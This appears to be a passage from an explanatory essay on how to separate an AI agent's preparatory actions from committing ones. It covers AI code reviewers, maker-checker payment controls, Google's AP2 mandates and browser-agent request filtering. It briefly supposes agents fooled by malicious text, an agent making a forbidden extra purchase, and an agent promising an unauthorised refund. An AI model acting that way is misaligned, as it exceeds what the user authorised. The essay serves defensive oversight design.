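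A second reviewer helps most when it fails for different reasons from the author. Suppose 2% of an agent's changes are harmful and the reviewer misses 10% of those. Then 0.2% of all changes are harmful and get through. But if all the harmful changes come from malicious text that also fools the reviewer, it will miss nearly all of them, and the figure will be nearly 2%. This risk is greater when the author and the reviewer use similar models.

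Human reviewers often miss things too, as Anthropic found in its experiment with approval prompts. Cornelißen thinks an AI review that examines the code is better than a person clicking through thirty routine dependency updates a week. That seems right in general, but dependency updates mostly change files that Copilot skips. More convincingly, Cornelißen suggests settings that let Copilot approve documentation, tests and translations, and have people approve code that handles logins or payments.

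### Dual control of payments

In many companies, one employee enters the payee, account number and amount for a bank transfer, and a second employee, using a separate login, must approve it before the money moves. This is called dual control, or "maker-checker", and it applies separation of privilege to payments.

Clark and Wilson set out a version of this rule for computer systems in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military security was mainly about keeping secrets, but they argued that businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error in their records. Their model has two main parts:

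- **Well-formed transactions.** Users can change important data only through approved programs that keep it consistent. A bookkeeping program, for example, makes every entry in two accounts that have to balance.
- **Separation of duty.** Different people carry out different parts of an operation.

Their example divides a purchase into authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorising payment. Someone who could do all four could pay an invented company for goods that never existed. If a different person does each part, this fraud requires a conspiracy.

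The computer enforces the division with a list of who may run which program on which data. The entry (Ana, prepare transfer, supplier payments) is equivalent to draft permission, and (Ben, release transfer, supplier payments) is equivalent to send permission. Clark and Wilson also required that anyone who certifies a program or its permitted uses have no right to run it. GitHub's default does not meet this standard, because administrators can write a branch's rules and then bypass them.

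An agent could take Ana's role, reading invoices and preparing transfers. But if Ben gives the agent its instructions and then releases its transfers, one person controls the whole payment. The company should treat Ben and the agent as one party, as GitHub does with its coding agent, and have someone else release the transfers.

As with bank details in an email draft, that person should check the account number against a record the agent didn't supply.

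### How Google's payment protocol records consent

A person shopping with an agent usually has no colleague to release the payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) instead gives the seller and the payment companies signed evidence of what the user authorised. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports that more than 60 firms supported the launch, including Mastercard, PayPal and Etsy. According to AP2, work on the standard continues at FIDO, an industry group for authentication standards.

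AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* calls these signed records mandates. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a specific basket of goods, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that the agent may pay for it. Both contain a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the merchant's signed checkout. If anyone changes the goods or the price, the code no longer matches.

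When the user is present, a purchase goes like this:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant returns a signed checkout with the exact terms.
2. A "trusted surface" displays the checkout and the payment, and the user approves both. AP2 requires this screen to run on ordinary software, without a language model.
3. The payment side checks the payment mandate and releases a payment credential, such as a card token.
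4. The merchant checks the checkout mandate and completes the sale.

This does for purchases what Apple's compose screen does for email, since the agent can't alter the version the user approves.

A user who will be absent approves "open" mandates beforehand. These contain the agent's public key, which ties them to that agent, and limits on the purchase. In AP2's *Flow Examples*, the user then leaves while the agent shops. The agent signs the final checkout itself, and ordinary software at the merchant and the payment companies checks it against the user's limits.

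Suppose a user authorises one pair of walking boots from a named shop, for up to $150, before Saturday:

| What the agent tries to buy | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Boots for $140 on Thursday | Accepted |
| Boots for $160 on Thursday | Refused |
| Boots for $140 in the wrong size | Accepted, unless the user specified a size |
| A second pair for $140 on Friday | Forbidden, but somebody has to notice |

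The third row is the familiar problem of a rule that doesn't quite match what the user wanted. For the last row, AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate unless it has received a rejection for the previous one. This rule depends on the agent following it, so the payment company should also track which mandates have already led to a purchase. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still allows the agent to finish, which limits the damage if a mandate is misused.

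After the purchase, the merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together can show what each party saw and accepted. This is much better evidence than a log entry recording that somebody clicked "yes", but AP2 leaves dispute handling to others.

The strength of the evidence depends on who signed. AP2 accepts a signature from a trusted agent provider in place of the user's own. This signature proves that the provider vouched for the user's consent, which is weaker evidence if the dispute is about whether the provider's software asked for it. AP2 also lets one company play several or even all of the roles, in which case there may be no independent check.

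### Questions for locating the boundary

Surapani and colleagues treat the tool call as the boundary where a model's plan becomes an externally visible action. That is a good place for software to check permissions. But saving a draft and sending it are both tool calls, so a developer still has to work out which calls are preparation and which ones commit the user. These questions help:

1. Who else can see the result?
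2. Can the user undo it, and at what cost?
3. Does it bind the user, legally or in other people's expectations?
4. Will another system act on it automatically?
5. Can the reviewer see everything that will take effect?

The table applies them to the moment when the agent has finished its part and nobody has approved anything.

| | Email draft | Calendar invitation | Pull request | Prepared payment |
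|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who else sees it | Normally nobody | Every attendee | Anyone with access to the repository | The colleague who releases it |
| Undoing it | Delete it | Cancel, which attendees will also notice | Close it, though leaked secrets stay leaked | Cancel it before release |
| Binds the user | No | Somewhat, since people plan around it | Not usually | No |
| Automatic effects | Few, if it is plain text | The server emails the attendees | Tests may run, and auto-merge may finish the job | None, unless the system releases it on a schedule |
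| What the reviewer can see | Everything, if the screen shows all recipients | Nothing beforehand, because it has already gone | The changed lines, but not the code inside a new dependency | The account number, but not whether it is the right one |

The email draft and the prepared payment count as preparation if the reviewer checks the details, but the calendar invitation is effectively a sent message. To get the equivalent of a draft, the agent could create an event with no attendees and let the user add them. The host application would have to enforce this, because Microsoft's permission to create events also allows inviting people.

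Whether opening a pull request is more like drafting or sending depends on how the repository is set up. It is much like drafting in a private repository where workflows wait for approval and a colleague has to review the final code. But in a public repository with automatic workflows, auto-merge and an AI approver, opening one may be the last step that any person controls. A team should therefore go through the questions again when somebody changes a setting.

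The fifth question is easy to neglect because a short change looks easy to review. One new line in a dependency file can bring in thousands of lines of someone else's code, and a transfer form shows only a few digits. In both cases the reviewer needs to check beyond the proposal, for example by scanning the new package or calling the supplier on a known number.

### Live chat and web browsers

Some work has no natural pause for review. In a live chat, the customer expects an answer within seconds and reads each message as it arrives. A company can have the agent suggest replies for an employee to send, but then it needs an employee in every conversation. If it wants the agent to chat alone, it has to limit what the agent can do during the chat. The agent might explain the refund policy freely but only prepare a refund, which an employee releases later. The agent could still promise a refund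 it shouldn't, and the company might have to honour that promise.

A browser agent's actions are harder to divide into preparing and committing because the agent works through clicks and keystrokes. The same kind of click can open a menu or buy a plane ticket. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to write security rules for individual clicks and keystrokes. Even filling in a form without submitting it may do more than prepare, since some sites save or transmit text as the user types.

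A system called ceLLMate applies rules to the requests a browser sends to a website. Whether an agent clicks "Place order" or presses Enter, the shop should receive a request to place an order, and software can block that request or hold it for approval. The method relies on the website's developers to explain what its requests do. Choosing the right rules automatically from a user's instructions is still a research problem.

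Until more sites provide that information, a user can create a rough boundary by limiting what the browser can access. An agent in a separate browser profile, with no saved cards or signed-in accounts, can compare prices and fill a basket, and the user can then open the shop in their own browser and pay. This doesn't work for tasks that require signing in, such as changing a booking, where the user has to watch the agent or accept that it may press the final button.
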